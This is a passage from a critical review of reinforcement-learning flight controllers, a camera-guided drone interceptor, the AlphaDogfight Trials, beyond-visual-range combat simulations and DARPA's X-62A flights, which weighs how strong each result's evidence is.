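F describes how the aircraft's motion continues by itself, and G describes how strongly and in which direction each control surface affects it. The program also estimates a cost-to-go, the discounted sum of future tracking errors and control effort. It approximates this sum with a quadratic function, so it can directly calculate the control movement that minimizes it. This estimate makes the method RL, but otherwise it resembles classical optimal control more than it resembles the racing policies.

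The controller had the narrow task of following automatically generated pitch-rate or roll-rate commands, one axis at a time, while the other control surfaces stayed fixed. It carried over nothing it had learned from one trial to the next. The journal version of the flight-test paper (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) lists 21 trials from November 2022 and August 2023, and marks 16 as meeting the specification. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) adds a December 2023 campaign, which brings the total to 29 successes in 36 trials.

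Five of the seven failures came in the first ten trials, when the controller learned its model, then its control law, and then stopped learning. In two of these failures, the controller learned an inverted model. If the signs in G are wrong, the controller moves a surface the wrong way, and moves it further as the error grows. In two others, the aircraft strayed from level flight, in one case after too short a period of learning. The team then let the controller keep learning throughout each trial, and only two of the next 26 trials failed.

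Those two failures are the most informative because they came closest to the project's purpose. The team used flaps and landing gear as harmless substitutes for damage, since both change how the aircraft flies. The controller coped when the crew set either one beforehand, although its response was somewhat oscillatory with the flaps fully extended to 40 degrees. It also coped when the landing gear went down or the flaps moved to 15 degrees while it was flying. It failed both times the flaps moved further, to 40 degrees, during a trial.

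The standard for success was also fairly lenient. One trial passed with an "oscillatory response", and the team had not yet verified requirements for overshoot and settling, or tested turbulence, engine failure or how the aircraft felt to a pilot. The flights are good evidence that a controller can learn to follow simple commands on a real jet within a minute or so, but they do not yet show that it could save a damaged one.

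### Training an interceptor

The policy in the 2026 study by van Hamersveld and colleagues had to do much more. It had to fly the interceptor and choose its path while keeping a moving target in view of a camera fixed in the aircraft's nose. Because a single network did all of this, any mistake about the aircraft's physics could affect the whole task.

The policy received an estimate of the target's position and speed, not the camera image. Detection software drew a box around anything it classified as a drone, and a Kalman filter computed the estimate from the boxes. The system estimated distance from the target's apparent width, assuming a wingspan of 1.7 metres. This works poorly at long range, where the target covers few pixels, and when the target turns and looks narrower. A policy trained directly on the boxes, without the filter, never learned to intercept reliably.

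Training had ten stages, and the policy had to intercept 75% of targets in each stage to move on to the next. It stayed below 75% in the ninth stage until the computing budget ran out, so it never trained on the tenth and hardest stage, which had the fastest targets and the strongest wind.

The simulator also mixed up two frames of reference, one fixed to the ground and one to the aircraft, which made turning about twice as hard as it really was. Nobody noticed the error until after the test flights. Van Hamersveld and colleagues see the successful flights as proof that the policy is robust. That is fair for this error, but a policy trained in a simulator that made turning too easy might have flown much worse.

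### Comparison with classical guidance

In the corrected simulator, the team compared the policy with two classical guidance laws. Pure pursuit turns the aircraft until its nose points at the target. Proportional navigation responds to how fast the direction to the target is changing and turns the aircraft to keep that direction constant. If the direction stays constant while the distance shrinks, the two aircraft are on course to collide. All three controllers used the same simulated camera and filter. An interception meant coming within three metres of the target.

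The policy did best in most conditions. Its clearest advantage was against targets that accelerated hard, where it intercepted 78%, compared with 62% for pure pursuit and 54% for proportional navigation. Van Hamersveld and colleagues highlight one exception, in which the target flew straight at 20 metres per second and pure pursuit succeeded 91.8% of the time, compared with 70.2% for the policy. Few training targets had been that fast. Pure pursuit tends to end up behind the target, and the gap to a fast target closes slowly, leaving time for small corrections.

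The direction of approach made the largest difference. The policy intercepted 83.3% of targets when it started behind them, 47.2% when it met them at 45 degrees and 57.6% head-on. Most of its training episodes had started with the target flying away from it. Pure pursuit did worse than the policy at 45 degrees (29.2%) and head-on (34.0%). Proportional navigation was the least sensitive to angle and beat the policy at 45 degrees.

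Some of the policy's advantage came from coping with a poor camera. When the team repeated the tests with an ideal camera, which had a 180-degree view and never missed a target within it, all three controllers improved. In the hardest stages, proportional navigation with the ideal camera slightly outperformed the policy with the realistic one. Missiles that use proportional navigation traditionally carry a sensor that swivels to follow the target, whereas the interceptor loses sight of its target if it turns too far. The classical laws also relied on an autopilot that the team had tuned by hand. Better tuning or a swivelling camera might narrow the gap.

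The exceptions matter because the study is meant to address long-range attack drones, which it describes as flying at more than 250 km/h at altitudes of one to two kilometres. The interceptor's top speed was about 144 km/h, and the policy lost to pure pursuit against the fast simulated target, which flew at 72 km/h.

### Flights against virtual and real targets

The team flew three kinds of test in the Netherlands. The first two used the simulated targets described earlier, and the third used a second aircraft of the same type.

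| Target | Attempts | Counted as successes | Evidence for the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual, stationary | 6 | 5 | Onboard video showing the aircraft pass through the target |
| Virtual, moving | 8 | 4 | Calculated positions, all within 3 metres |
| Real aircraft | 6 | 3 | Video estimates of 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres |

In two of the five successful passes in the first row, the pilot switched the policy off just before the aircraft reached the target. The aircraft continued through the target without any input from the pilot, and the team counted both passes as successes. The policy was in control to the end in three of the six passes.

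The moving virtual target, which followed an oval course at eight metres per second, gave the most precise results. The interceptor's best pass came within 0.3 metres of it. Two other attempts missed by 5.6 and 7.3 metres, and in the last two the interceptor steered away and the team broke off. The angle of approach had a less clear effect than in simulation. One nearly head-on attempt came within 0.8 metres, but another missed by 7.3 metres. Eight attempts are too few to tell much about whether the weakness seen in simulation carries over to real flight.

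In the final test, the real target flew a rectangular pattern at 90 metres while its pilot made evasive movements. People aimed the interceptor and switched the policy on only after they saw a detection on the camera feed, so the policy handled only the last part of the chase.

None of the three successes against the real aircraft was shown to meet the three-metre criterion that Van Hamersveld and colleagues used everywhere else. Both pilots took over to avoid a collision when the aircraft came close, so the policy never completed an approach. In the second and third successes, the interceptor passed underneath the target and the clearest images come from before the closest point, so the true distances were probably smaller than the reported 6.0 and 8.1 metres. In the first success, the two aircraft banked away from each other, and the team considers the reported distance of 3.3 metres quite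 accurate.

The target's flight log became corrupted 17 seconds after launch, so there is no independent record to settle the matter. The team cites the Kalman filter's last distance estimates of 3, 4 and 6 metres as support. But the filter used the same camera and also estimated distance from the target's apparent size, so the two methods could share an error. The team also compared the interceptor's path with the target's planned route, but that route leaves out the target's evasive movements.

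The flights show that a policy trained entirely in simulation could bring a real aircraft within a few metres of another that was trying to avoid it, a considerable achievement for a system with one camera. They don't establish how often it would have come within three metres if the pilots had let it continue. The target was also much slower than the drones the study addresses. The team assumed an airspeed of 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when it reconstructed the flights.

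### What went wrong in the air

Some early failures came from small mismatches between the training program and the aircraft. The policy had trained with 40 to 50 updates a second, but the software on the aircraft at first supplied only 10 to 20. Fixing this was one of the key steps towards a working system. An earlier version of the policy also received the time since the engagement began, which was always small in simulation. On the aircraft, the program ran continuously while people switched its control on and off, so the number grew far beyond anything in training and the policy behaved unpredictably. The team removed the input, which had served no purpose.

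The failures against virtual targets probably had a similar cause. When the interceptor steered away from the moving target, it also reduced its throttle, as it had in simulation after losing a target for some time. The team suspects that the filter had estimated a distance and position for the target well outside the range seen in training. In the one clear failure against the stationary target, the aircraft also turned away, about 70 metres short, and reduced its throttle, but the team had not recorded the filter's estimates on that flight and couldn't confirm the cause. The detector can't have caused any of these failures, because a program was supplying the detections.

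At least one failure against the real aircraft came from the detector. In the first engagement, it picked out a bird or another aircraft, which the people watching the camera feed also mistook for the target. They switched the policy on, and it chased an object the detector was already losing. After six seconds, the policy had received no detection for 3.7 seconds and was still flying normally towards the filter's prediction.

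Van Hamersveld and colleagues present that persistence as a strength, and in the fifth engagement it probably was one. The filter's distance estimate jumped from 12 metres to 54, perhaps because the detector had briefly locked on to something else, and the target disappeared for 1.7 seconds. The interceptor kept going, found the real target and finished the approach. But the policy could not distinguish the two situations. The simulator had included missed detections and badly placed boxes but never a false target, so the policy had no training in rejecting one. The human check should have caught the error, but it failed at the same moment.

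Even in successful flights, the policy swung the rudder back and forth, making the aircraft visibly yaw from side to side, and nobody could explain why. The swinging died down as the target came closer. The team fed the policy false distances and found that the swinging depended on the reported distance rather than the real one.

The team tested several explanations for the swinging. The policy didn't seem to be moving the camera sideways to judge distance better, because the swinging was unchanged when a perfect camera made this unnecessary. Nor did it seem to be sweeping the camera to find a lost target again, since it seemed to find targets just as well without the swinging. It also didn't seem to be using yaw as a brake, because the aircraft flew at about the same speed either way. The error in the simulator seemed an unlikely cause too. When the team had a conventional damper control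 the rudder, the interception rate barely changed. They concluded that a neural network controller can remain partly a black box.

### One policy out of more than 120

The team trained more than 120 policies, with varying success in simulation, and reports results only for the one that intercepted targets in real flight. They stopped developing new policies once this one had succeeded against stationary virtual targets. Because they chose it partly for that result, its score of five out of six probably overstates how well it would do if the test were repeated. The later tests are fairer because the team kept the policy unchanged for them. None of the results shows how often the same training method would produce a policy that works in real flight.

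The team tested the two classical guidance laws, pure pursuit and proportional navigation, only in simulation, so all the evidence that RL did better comes from simulation. The team had no measurements of the detector's performance and had to guess how unreliable it would be. If the real detector is less erratic than the simulated one, either classical law might have done as well as RL on the same aircraft.

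## Simulated air combat: the AlphaDogfight Trials and long-range engagements

The interceptor's targets could turn away but not shoot back. In air combat, a manoeuvre that brings an opponent into range can also bring the aircraft into the opponent's range, so a policy has to balance attack against exposure. It learns this by losing many fights, so most of the research is done in simulation, which provides the weakest level of evidence.

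The best-known test is the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA held in 2019 and 2020. The contest covered only dogfights, which take place within visual range. DARPA used it as a low-risk first step towards its Air Combat Evolution programme, which later put trained agents in control of a real F-16.

### Eight teams and a human pilot

The eight teams in the AlphaDogfight Trials ranged from a four-person firm to major defence contractors, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory ran the contest and built its simulator on open-source flight software. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the practice opponents the laboratory supplied. The simplest flew straight and level, like a cruise missile. Another followed a script and could slow down sharply to make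 an attacker closing in from behind overshoot. The strongest had learned through self-play, without human examples.

The teams' agents often flew into the ground at first, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. Within four months, the leading agents were flying something like the basic manoeuvres that fighter pilots learn. The finals were held in August 2020.

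Heron Systems, a company with 30 employees, won the AlphaDogfight Trials. In rounds of 20 fights, its agent beat Aurora Flight Sciences by 17 kills to 2 and Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4. It then won all five fights against a human pilot with the call sign Banger, who wore a virtual-reality headset. Trevithick (2020), in *AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight*, identifies Banger as an F-16 pilot in the Air National Guard and a graduate of the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of that course by five fights to none.

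Banger lost the first four fights quickly, when the two aircraft met head-on. In the fifth, the pilot manoeuvred hard to survive these passes and lasted longer, but still lost. The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* counts 15 valid uses of the gun by the agent and none by the pilot.

That count is stronger evidence than the score. An agent with only a 55% chance of winning each fight would win five in a row about one time in twenty. Five fights also gave the pilot little chance to find a weakness. The contest rules prevented the agents from learning during the tournament, according to the newsletter article *AI Versus Ace*, so a pilot who found a weakness could have kept exploiting it. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) reported that DARPA planned to take the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base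 so that other pilots could try.

*AI Versus Ace* also credits Heron's agent with 4 billion training dogfights, or roughly 12 years of combat experience. These figures are inconsistent, since each fight would have lasted only about a tenth of a second. The 4 billion may instead count decisions, which would take nearly 13 years at ten a second.

### Three specialists and a selector

Lockheed Martin's agent had three specialist policies, each able to fight on its own, and a selector that chose among them ten times a second.

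One specialist aimed for what pilots call the control zone, a cone-shaped area behind an opponent's tail. An attacker who stays there keeps the advantage whatever the opponent does. The agent also lost reward if its opponent reached the same position behind it.

The other two specialists were shooters, which attacked from any side and tried to stay out of the opponent's sights. The aggressive shooter got a larger reward for close shots, which do more damage but leave it more exposed to a counter-attack. The conservative shooter got the same reward at almost any distance within range, so it held on to a firing position even when the damage was small. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched recordings of the specialists, and the team adjusted the rewards until the flying looked right.

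The team then froze the specialists and trained the selector with a reward close to the contest's own scoring. The selector earned credit for having the opponent in its sights and a matching penalty for being in the opponent's sights. The pilots' advice shaped the available skills, but the selector learned when to use each one from this simpler reward, which limits the risk that shaped rewards pull an agent away from winning. Against every opponent in the team's tests, the selector won at least as often as the best single specialist.

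The team compared 13 versions of the agent, each over 300 fights, and entered the version with the largest margin of wins over losses. Its results were:

| Opponent (100 fights each) | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's first selector agent | 64 | 15 | 21 |
| Conservative shooter alone | 62 | 26 | 12 |
| Aggressive shooter alone | 65 | 16 | 19 |

The margin of 134 was a large improvement on the first version's 52, but its small lead over the runner-up's 126 could be due to chance. The first version also appears to have beaten itself by 58 fights to 18, although each side flew every starting position and the two should have finished about level. Pope and colleagues do not explain this result. Whatever its cause, it makes the comparison between versions more trustworthy than any single win rate.

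The team also built all three test opponents itself. It chose them because they resembled earlier versions of its competitors' agents, but Heron's agent had changed by the final.

### Why head-on attacks paid

An aircraft in the contest scored whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, two degrees wide, at a distance *d* between 500 and 3,000 feet:

damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500

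This gives 0.8 at 1,000 feet and 0.2 at 2,500 feet, so one second of accurate pointing at the shorter distance counted as much as four seconds at the longer one.

As two aircraft fly straight at each other through this whole range at a steady closing speed, the damage rate rises evenly from 0 to 1, averaging 0.5. The Navy commander estimates that a head-on pass leaves about three seconds to shoot, so perfect aim would do 1.5 units of damage. Pope and colleagues do not give an aircraft's starting health in these units. If it was 1, a single pass with perfect aim was more than enough to win.

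The opponent could score in the same way, so the pass favoured whichever aircraft aimed first and held its aim longest. Three-quarters of the available damage came in the nearer half of the range, so an aircraft that turned away early gave up most of its chance to do damage. Getting behind an opponent gave a safer shot, but it took time, and an accurate opponent could win before then.

The scoring also seems not to have penalized collisions. Pope and colleagues list no penalty for hitting the other aircraft. A fight ended when an aircraft ran out of health, when one dropped below 1,000 feet, or after five minutes. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Heron's agent flew straight at its opponents and turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision.

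Lockheed Martin's agent lost the final largely because it broke off its attacks sooner. It scored 7% more hits than Heron's agent, but from further away, so each did less damage. It tended to stop attacking inside 800 feet and position itself for the next exchange, while Heron's agent kept attacking. About 23% of the damage available on a steady head-on pass comes between 800 and 500 feet. Heron's aircraft ended many of the fights nearly out of health, so the extra damage from those 300 feet could easily have decided them.

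The team attributed this habit to the way it had trained the agent. Fights that began with one aircraft in firing position ended so quickly that the shooters gained little experience from them, so the team gave both aircraft ten times the normal health. A single pass could then rarely finish a fight, and preparing for the next one was more useful than it would be in the contest. The policies also had no information about the opponent's health, so they could not tell when it was almost beaten and press the attack. These explanations fit the pattern of the fights, but the team did not test them by retraining the agent.

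Human pilots had good reasons to avoid head-on gun attacks. The Navy bans them in training because of the risk of a mid-air collision, so most pilots never build the habit. The commander who wrote for The War Zone considered the attack a low-probability shot for a human even without the ban, since the pilot has to aim while avoiding the other aircraft. A pilot who destroys an opponent at very close range may then fly through the wreckage. Banger had spent his career learning to avoid these risks, which had no consequences for the agents in simulation.

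The agents' tactics therefore made sense under the contest's scoring. Col. Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, was less sure that they would make sense elsewhere. He suggested in The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) that the winning agent might have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact" of the simulation.

### What the simulator left out

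Noise-free information about their opponents gave the agents a large advantage. A real aircraft would have to estimate an opponent's position and motion from radar, cameras and other sensors, which can lose a target in a hard turn. DeMay and colleagues call this perfect information unrealistic, but conclude that the contest showed AI agents surpassing human experts.

The pilot got some of the same information through a headset, which showed the opponent's distance and closing speed, pointed towards the opponent when it was out of view, and flashed red when the pilot was taking hits. The organisers intended this display to match what the agents received, but the pilot had to read it while flying, whereas the agent received every number at once. Because both sides were given good information to use, the contest did not test how well an agent would gather it.

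The simulated gun was also much easier to use than a real one. Pressman (2020), in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*, compares it to a laser beam. A pilot firing real shells has to aim at where the target will be when they arrive, but in the simulator, pointing the nose at the target was enough. This removed a source of error from aiming, the skill that decided most of Heron's fights.

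Nobody in the contest could be hurt, which helped the human pilot, Banger, as well as the agents. In the last fight, both aircraft spent a long time turning at 9 g (nine times the force of gravity). In a real F-16, a pilot would have had to strain the muscles in the legs and abdomen to stay conscious. Banger did not have to do this, but he also lacked the physical sensations that tell a pilot what the aircraft is doing.

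Finally, the only other aircraft in each fight was an enemy. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former Navy fighter pilot, wrote that dogfighting is so rule-based that humans had no chance, and that telling combatants from non-combatants would be more impressive.

DARPA officials drew different conclusions. David Honey, the agency's acting deputy director, said the tools were ready for weapons designers to use, while Javorsek said that pilots never trust simulation alone. The evidence better supports Javorsek's caution, because the contest measured aiming and manoeuvring under conditions that removed most of the difficulty of sensing and shooting.

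### Rounding differences that changed the winner

Lockheed Martin's team found that the winner of a fight could depend on which type of graphics processor ran the agent. When they moved trained agents to processors of a different design from those used in training, identical starting positions sometimes produced a different winner. Identical networks given identical inputs on both kinds of processor produced outputs that differed by about one millionth. The team suspected that the processors round numbers differently but had not confirmed it.

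A difference of one millionth in a single command has no visible effect, but the agent gave 50 commands a second, and each one slightly changed the aircraft's motion and therefore the agent's next input. The differences grew as the fight went on. An aircraft scored only when its nose was within about one degree of the target, so a small change in its path could turn a hit into a miss.

To address this, the team trained the policies with less precise numbers, cutting every input to six decimal places and every command to two. Commands of 0.374213 and 0.374214, for example, both became 0.37. The version that entered the finals used this method and had the best test results of all 13 versions, so the coarser commands did no obvious harm.

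Truncating commands to two decimal places makes mismatches rarer but doesn't rule them out. For example, 0.369999 and 0.370000 differ by only one millionth, but they become 0.36 and 0.37. If outputs always differed by that amount, about one value in ten thousand would be truncated to a different number. The agent set 200 values a second (four controls, 50 times each), so a mismatch would occur about once every 50 seconds of flight. Many fights ended sooner. Pope and colleagues do not report how often the winner still changed after truncation was introduced.

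If a difference of one millionth can reverse the result, many fights must have been close to even at some point, so a single fight is limited evidence of which side is better. Developers also need to test a policy on the processor that will run it in flight, because its record on the training computer may not carry over.

### Beyond visual range

Javorsek said that dogfights would probably be less likely in future and that DARPA used them as a first step towards more demanding missions. Most modern air combat takes place beyond visual range (BVR), where pilots depend on radar and missiles. Gorton and colleagues at Norway's defence research establishment recommended that researchers put more emphasis on BVR combat and on agents that work together.

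Their main interest was pilot training. The computer-controlled opponents in today's training simulators are predictable, so instructors often have to steer them by hand. A learned opponent would be used only in simulation, so it avoids the sim-to-real gap, but it still has to behave realistically enough to teach pilots something useful.

Beyond-visual-range (BVR) combat lacks much of what made the AlphaDogfight problem manageable. An aircraft may know about an opponent only from an intermittent radar contact or a partner's message. It carries only a few missiles and cannot take back a wasted one. The result of a shot also arrives late. In one simulated example from *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026), a missile launched from 30 kilometres away took 28 or 36 seconds to hit, depending on how it steered.

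Such delays make it hard for an RL algorithm to connect a decision with its result. The dogfighting agents made 50 decisions a second, and at that rate a 30-second missile flight spans 1,500 decisions. BVR researchers therefore usually let the policy decide less often and leave the moment-to-moment flying to a classical controller.

### Two against two

In a Brazilian project that took this approach, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama trained policies for fights between two pairs of simulated F-16s (*Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, 2026). Each aircraft had a radar, a receiver that warned of enemy radar, a data link to its partner and six missiles. The fights began head-on, with the pairs 20 to 60 nautical miles (37 to 111 kilometres) apart.

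A behaviour tree of expert-written rules controlled most of what each aircraft did, with branches for avoiding collisions, reacting to threats, flying in formation and returning to base. The researchers replaced only the engagement branch with a learned policy, which chose a heading and a speed but did not control firing. It made a decision about every five seconds, so it made only about six during a 30-second missile flight.

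In one setup, the policy controlled the lead aircraft of a pair, and the other aircraft followed rules. In the other setup, a shared policy controlled both aircraft. The opponents followed rules in both setups.

The main reward term measured which side was pointing at the other. Each pairing of a friendly aircraft with an opponent scored 1 if the friendly aircraft pointed straight at an opponent that was facing directly away, 0 if they faced each other, and −1 if the positions were reversed. The reward averaged all four pairings, so the team gained nothing if one aircraft improved its position while its partner's worsened by the same amount. A second term rewarded having the speed to exploit a good angle.

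Dantas and colleagues first tried rewarding each aircraft separately, but in those informal trials the aircraft pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered. Brazilian Air Force pilots who watched recordings of aircraft trained with the team reward recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training.

The researchers compared four algorithms, training each one five times in each setup. PPO reached the highest reward in both. SAC was stable but settled at a lower reward. A2C barely improved, and TD3 improved early and then got worse. All four ran with mostly default settings, so careful tuning might change the ranking.

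Dantas and colleagues report average reward and fight length, neither of which shows how often the learned aircraft won. The reward has no term for shooting down an opponent or surviving, and a fight ended when either side lost an aircraft or when another branch of the behaviour tree took over. The researchers interpret short fights with high reward as decisive engagements, which is plausible, but a count of losses on each side would have shown whether they were.

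Other simplifications limit the result. The aircraft stayed at a constant altitude, so they could not climb or dive to gain an advantage. The policy's observation covered every pairing of aircraft. The paper does not explain what the policy received when a radar lost contact, so it is unclear how much the policy had to handle partial information.

### One policy in five aircraft

Sun and Tan do report win rates. They built an open simulator, BVR Sim, that allows different types of fighter in the same engagement. The policy chooses changes in heading, altitude and speed, and decides when to fire. The simulator selects the target and the missile, and a classical controller for each aircraft type moves the control surfaces.

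A policy trained with PPO on a simulated F-16 was used, unchanged, to command five types of aircraft. Each entry in the table covers 960 one-on-one fights, always against the same rule-based opponent. The test was run twice, once with each aircraft's own controller and once with the F-16's controller in every aircraft.

| Aircraft | Wins with its own controller | Wins with the F-16's controller |
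|---|---|---|
| F-16 (used in training) | 52.8% | 53.1% |
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% |

The conditions in the F-16 row were the same both times, so its gap of 0.3 points suggests roughly how much the results vary by chance. Most of the other gaps are far larger. With the wrong controller, the F-22 went from winning four fights in five to none, although the policy making the tactical decisions had not changed.

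The classical layer beneath the tactical policy thus limited how well the policy transferred to new aircraft. Win rates also depend heavily on the aircraft, since the same policy won 80% of its fights in one type and 22% in another. Training on all five types raised the average win rate with matched controllers from 47% to 55%. The study is less informative about RL methods because the individual fight records were lost, leaving only totals. Sun and Tan also trained pairs of aircraft with two multi-agent algorithms, but they ran each only once and present the rising rewards as a check that the software works.

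Sun and Tan compare their simulator with other open ones: BVR Gym, which fires missiles automatically; B-ACE, a lightweight program with its own simpler flight model; and Light Aircraft Game, which mainly covers close combat. The simulators differ in their aircraft, weapons and permitted actions, so win rates from different simulators are not comparable. Many earlier BVR agents ran in closed simulators, so Dantas and colleagues could not compare their results with previous work.

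Even the open programs leave out much of real BVR combat. BVR Sim uses simplified radar and missile data from public sources, and it models jamming, communications, terrain and weather only partly. These gaps matter more at long range than in a dogfight, because much of BVR combat is finding the opponent and avoiding detection.

### How much the opponent matters

A high success rate can reflect a weak opponent. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) combined RL with imitation of expert flying and reached success rates of up to 100%. The agent had to chase an aircraft, keep it in its sights for five seconds and hit it with its only missile. The target followed a predictable path, flying straight, weaving or circling, so the test does not show how the agent would handle an aircraft that fought back. The success rate is also not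 comparable with the 53% that the F-16 policy achieved in BVR Sim, because the two agents faced different problems.

Training against fixed opponents can also teach a policy to rely on their habits. If an opponent always turns the same way under threat, the policy can earn a high reward by preparing for that turn, but it may have no good response to an opponent that turns the other way. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study and plan to use self-play against opponents that adapt.

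Varied opponents reduce the problem, but performance still depends on the match-up. Lockheed Martin's conservative shooter won an average of 28 fights in 100 against the team's most aggressive agents and 22 against its most defensive ones. The aggressive shooter did slightly better against the defensive agents. No specialist was best against every opponent, so a ranking based on one opponent could easily change with another.

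The AlphaDogfight Trials tested robustness better than the BVR studies did, because each of the eight agents had to fight designs built by other teams. Heron's agent recorded 213 kills and 16 losses against other programs over the three days of the finals. Lockheed Martin's agent had trained against more than thirty opponents and comfortably beaten its test opponents, but it lost 16 to 4 to Heron's. Neither the Brazilian study nor BVR Sim's published tests include an opponent from an independent team, let alone one trained to exploit the policy's weaknesses.

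## Fighter aircraft flown by trained agents: X-62A, VENOM F-16s, Gripen E and uncrewed fighters

In this field, an agent is a trained policy together with the software around it. The agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials fought only in simulation. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme then put trained agents in control of a real fighter, and by the end of 2026 agents had also flown a more ordinary F-16 and a Swedish Gripen. These flights involved real air and engines, and eventually real sensors, instead of simulated ones. They are harder to assess than the drone research because most of the evidence comes from announcements by the organisations that ran the tests. These announcements include few results and often omit the training method.

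### An F-16 that imitates other aircraft

ACE used the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that belongs to the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base. Engineers can program it to handle like a different aircraft. Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight controls engineer for the X-62A, says in TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* that agents send it commands "as if they were sending commands into the simulated model of VISTA".

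In the X-62A, the agent decides how to manoeuvre. Software from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which also ran the AlphaDogfight Trials, connects the agent to the aircraft, supplies simulated weapons and applies the training rules. The aircraft's own flight control system moves the control surfaces. APL says the agents can't fly the aircraft without its software. The public accounts don't specify whether the agents commanded stick movements, turn rates or something broader, so it is unclear how much of the flying the agents did.

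The design makes testing faster but makes the results harder to apply to other aircraft. Engineers can adjust the aircraft's responses as well as the agent, which probably narrows the sim-to-real gap. The BVR Sim tests showed how much a policy can depend on the low-level controller it commands, so an agent that flies the X-62A well might need more work before it could fly an ordinary F-16.

### First flights, December 2022

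DARPA had planned to test the agents on smaller aircraft first. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who ran the programme, says the X-62A let the team skip this stage and save at least a year.

The aircraft made 12 test flights for two programmes between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. ACE's agents practised dogfighting against computer-generated opponents. Agents from the Air Force Research Laboratory's Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO) programme flew one-on-one engagements beyond visual range, also against a simulated adversary. Engineers could replace one agent with another in minutes, and pilots sometimes completed tests for both programmes within hours.

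EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Applied Physics Laboratory supplied ACE's agents. Shield AI had bought Heron Systems, the winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in 2021. Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* gives a 17-hour period for the ACE tests, which is presumably flying time, since DARPA describes flights over several days.

A safety pilot was aboard the real aircraft, and the opponents and weapons were simulated. Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", and considered such differences normal when moving to live flight.

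DARPA mentioned the X-62A differences in one sentence and did not describe them. They could have been anything from slightly wider turns to lost fights. Bøhn and colleagues, by contrast, described both the oscillations of their flying wing and their search for the cause, so other researchers could learn from the failure.

An AACO official said that the team trained its agents in simulation, updated them with flight data and could fly the new versions within hours. The later flights are therefore evidence for combining simulation with real data, as Swift's designers did, and not for zero-shot transfer alone.

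### Dogfights with a crewed F-16

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that the engagements took place over a couple of weeks. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined closing speed, they were a little over one second from meeting.

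Heron's agent came much closer than this to its opponents in the AlphaDogfight Trials. Under the contest's scoring, about 84% of the damage available in a steady head-on pass came inside 2,000 feet. If the real aircraft never came closer than that, an agent could not have used most of the tactic that won the simulated contest. The September flights therefore did not repeat Heron's victory in real aircraft, although they came from the same programme.

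Using a human opponent was a real advance because nobody had programmed the pilot's decisions. But neither aircraft fired anything. It is also unclear how the agent knew where its opponent was, though it probably received the other aircraft's position electronically instead of finding it with radar or a camera. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, lists real-world sensors, contested environments and non-cooperative adversaries among what the X-62A work did not yet include. The human pilot was in a planned test and had no reason to hide or to interfere with the agent's data.

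Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the X-62A carried two safety pilots. Kohler reports that during the dogfights they never had to use the safety switch, which disconnects the agent. This statement covers only the dogfights and only the pilots' switch. The aircraft also had automatic "safety trips" to keep it within its flight limits and prevent collisions. If one of these ended an engagement, the pilots would not have needed their switch. The announcements do not state how often the safety trips intervened.

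One speaker in DARPA's video about the tests said that there had been no violations of the training rules, and credited the X-62A's safety features with letting the team take greater technical risks. This is good evidence that the agents, automatic limits and pilots together could fly these engagements safely, but weaker evidence of what the agents would have done without the limits and pilots.

The ACE programme's main aims were safety and trust. It was meant to let a pilot leave close combat to an agent and concentrate on the wider battle. To find out whether pilots would do so, researchers at the University of Iowa fitted two-seat L-29 jet trainers with sensors that recorded pilots' physical responses in flight. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said the team had chosen dogfighting as a first problem for testing AI in the air, so seeing ACE only as a dogfighting project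 missed the point.

On 2 May 2024, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A while an agent flew it. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that the aircraft pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour. The flight showed that officials trusted the agent enough to put Kendall aboard, but a single demonstration with a safety pilot adds little to the evidence about the agent's performance.

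### What the 21 flights count

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) cites a Defense Department update that counts 21 ACE test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. TWZ reports that the flights fell into three test windows and that all the opponents in the first window were simulated, so not all 21 flights were dogfights against a human.

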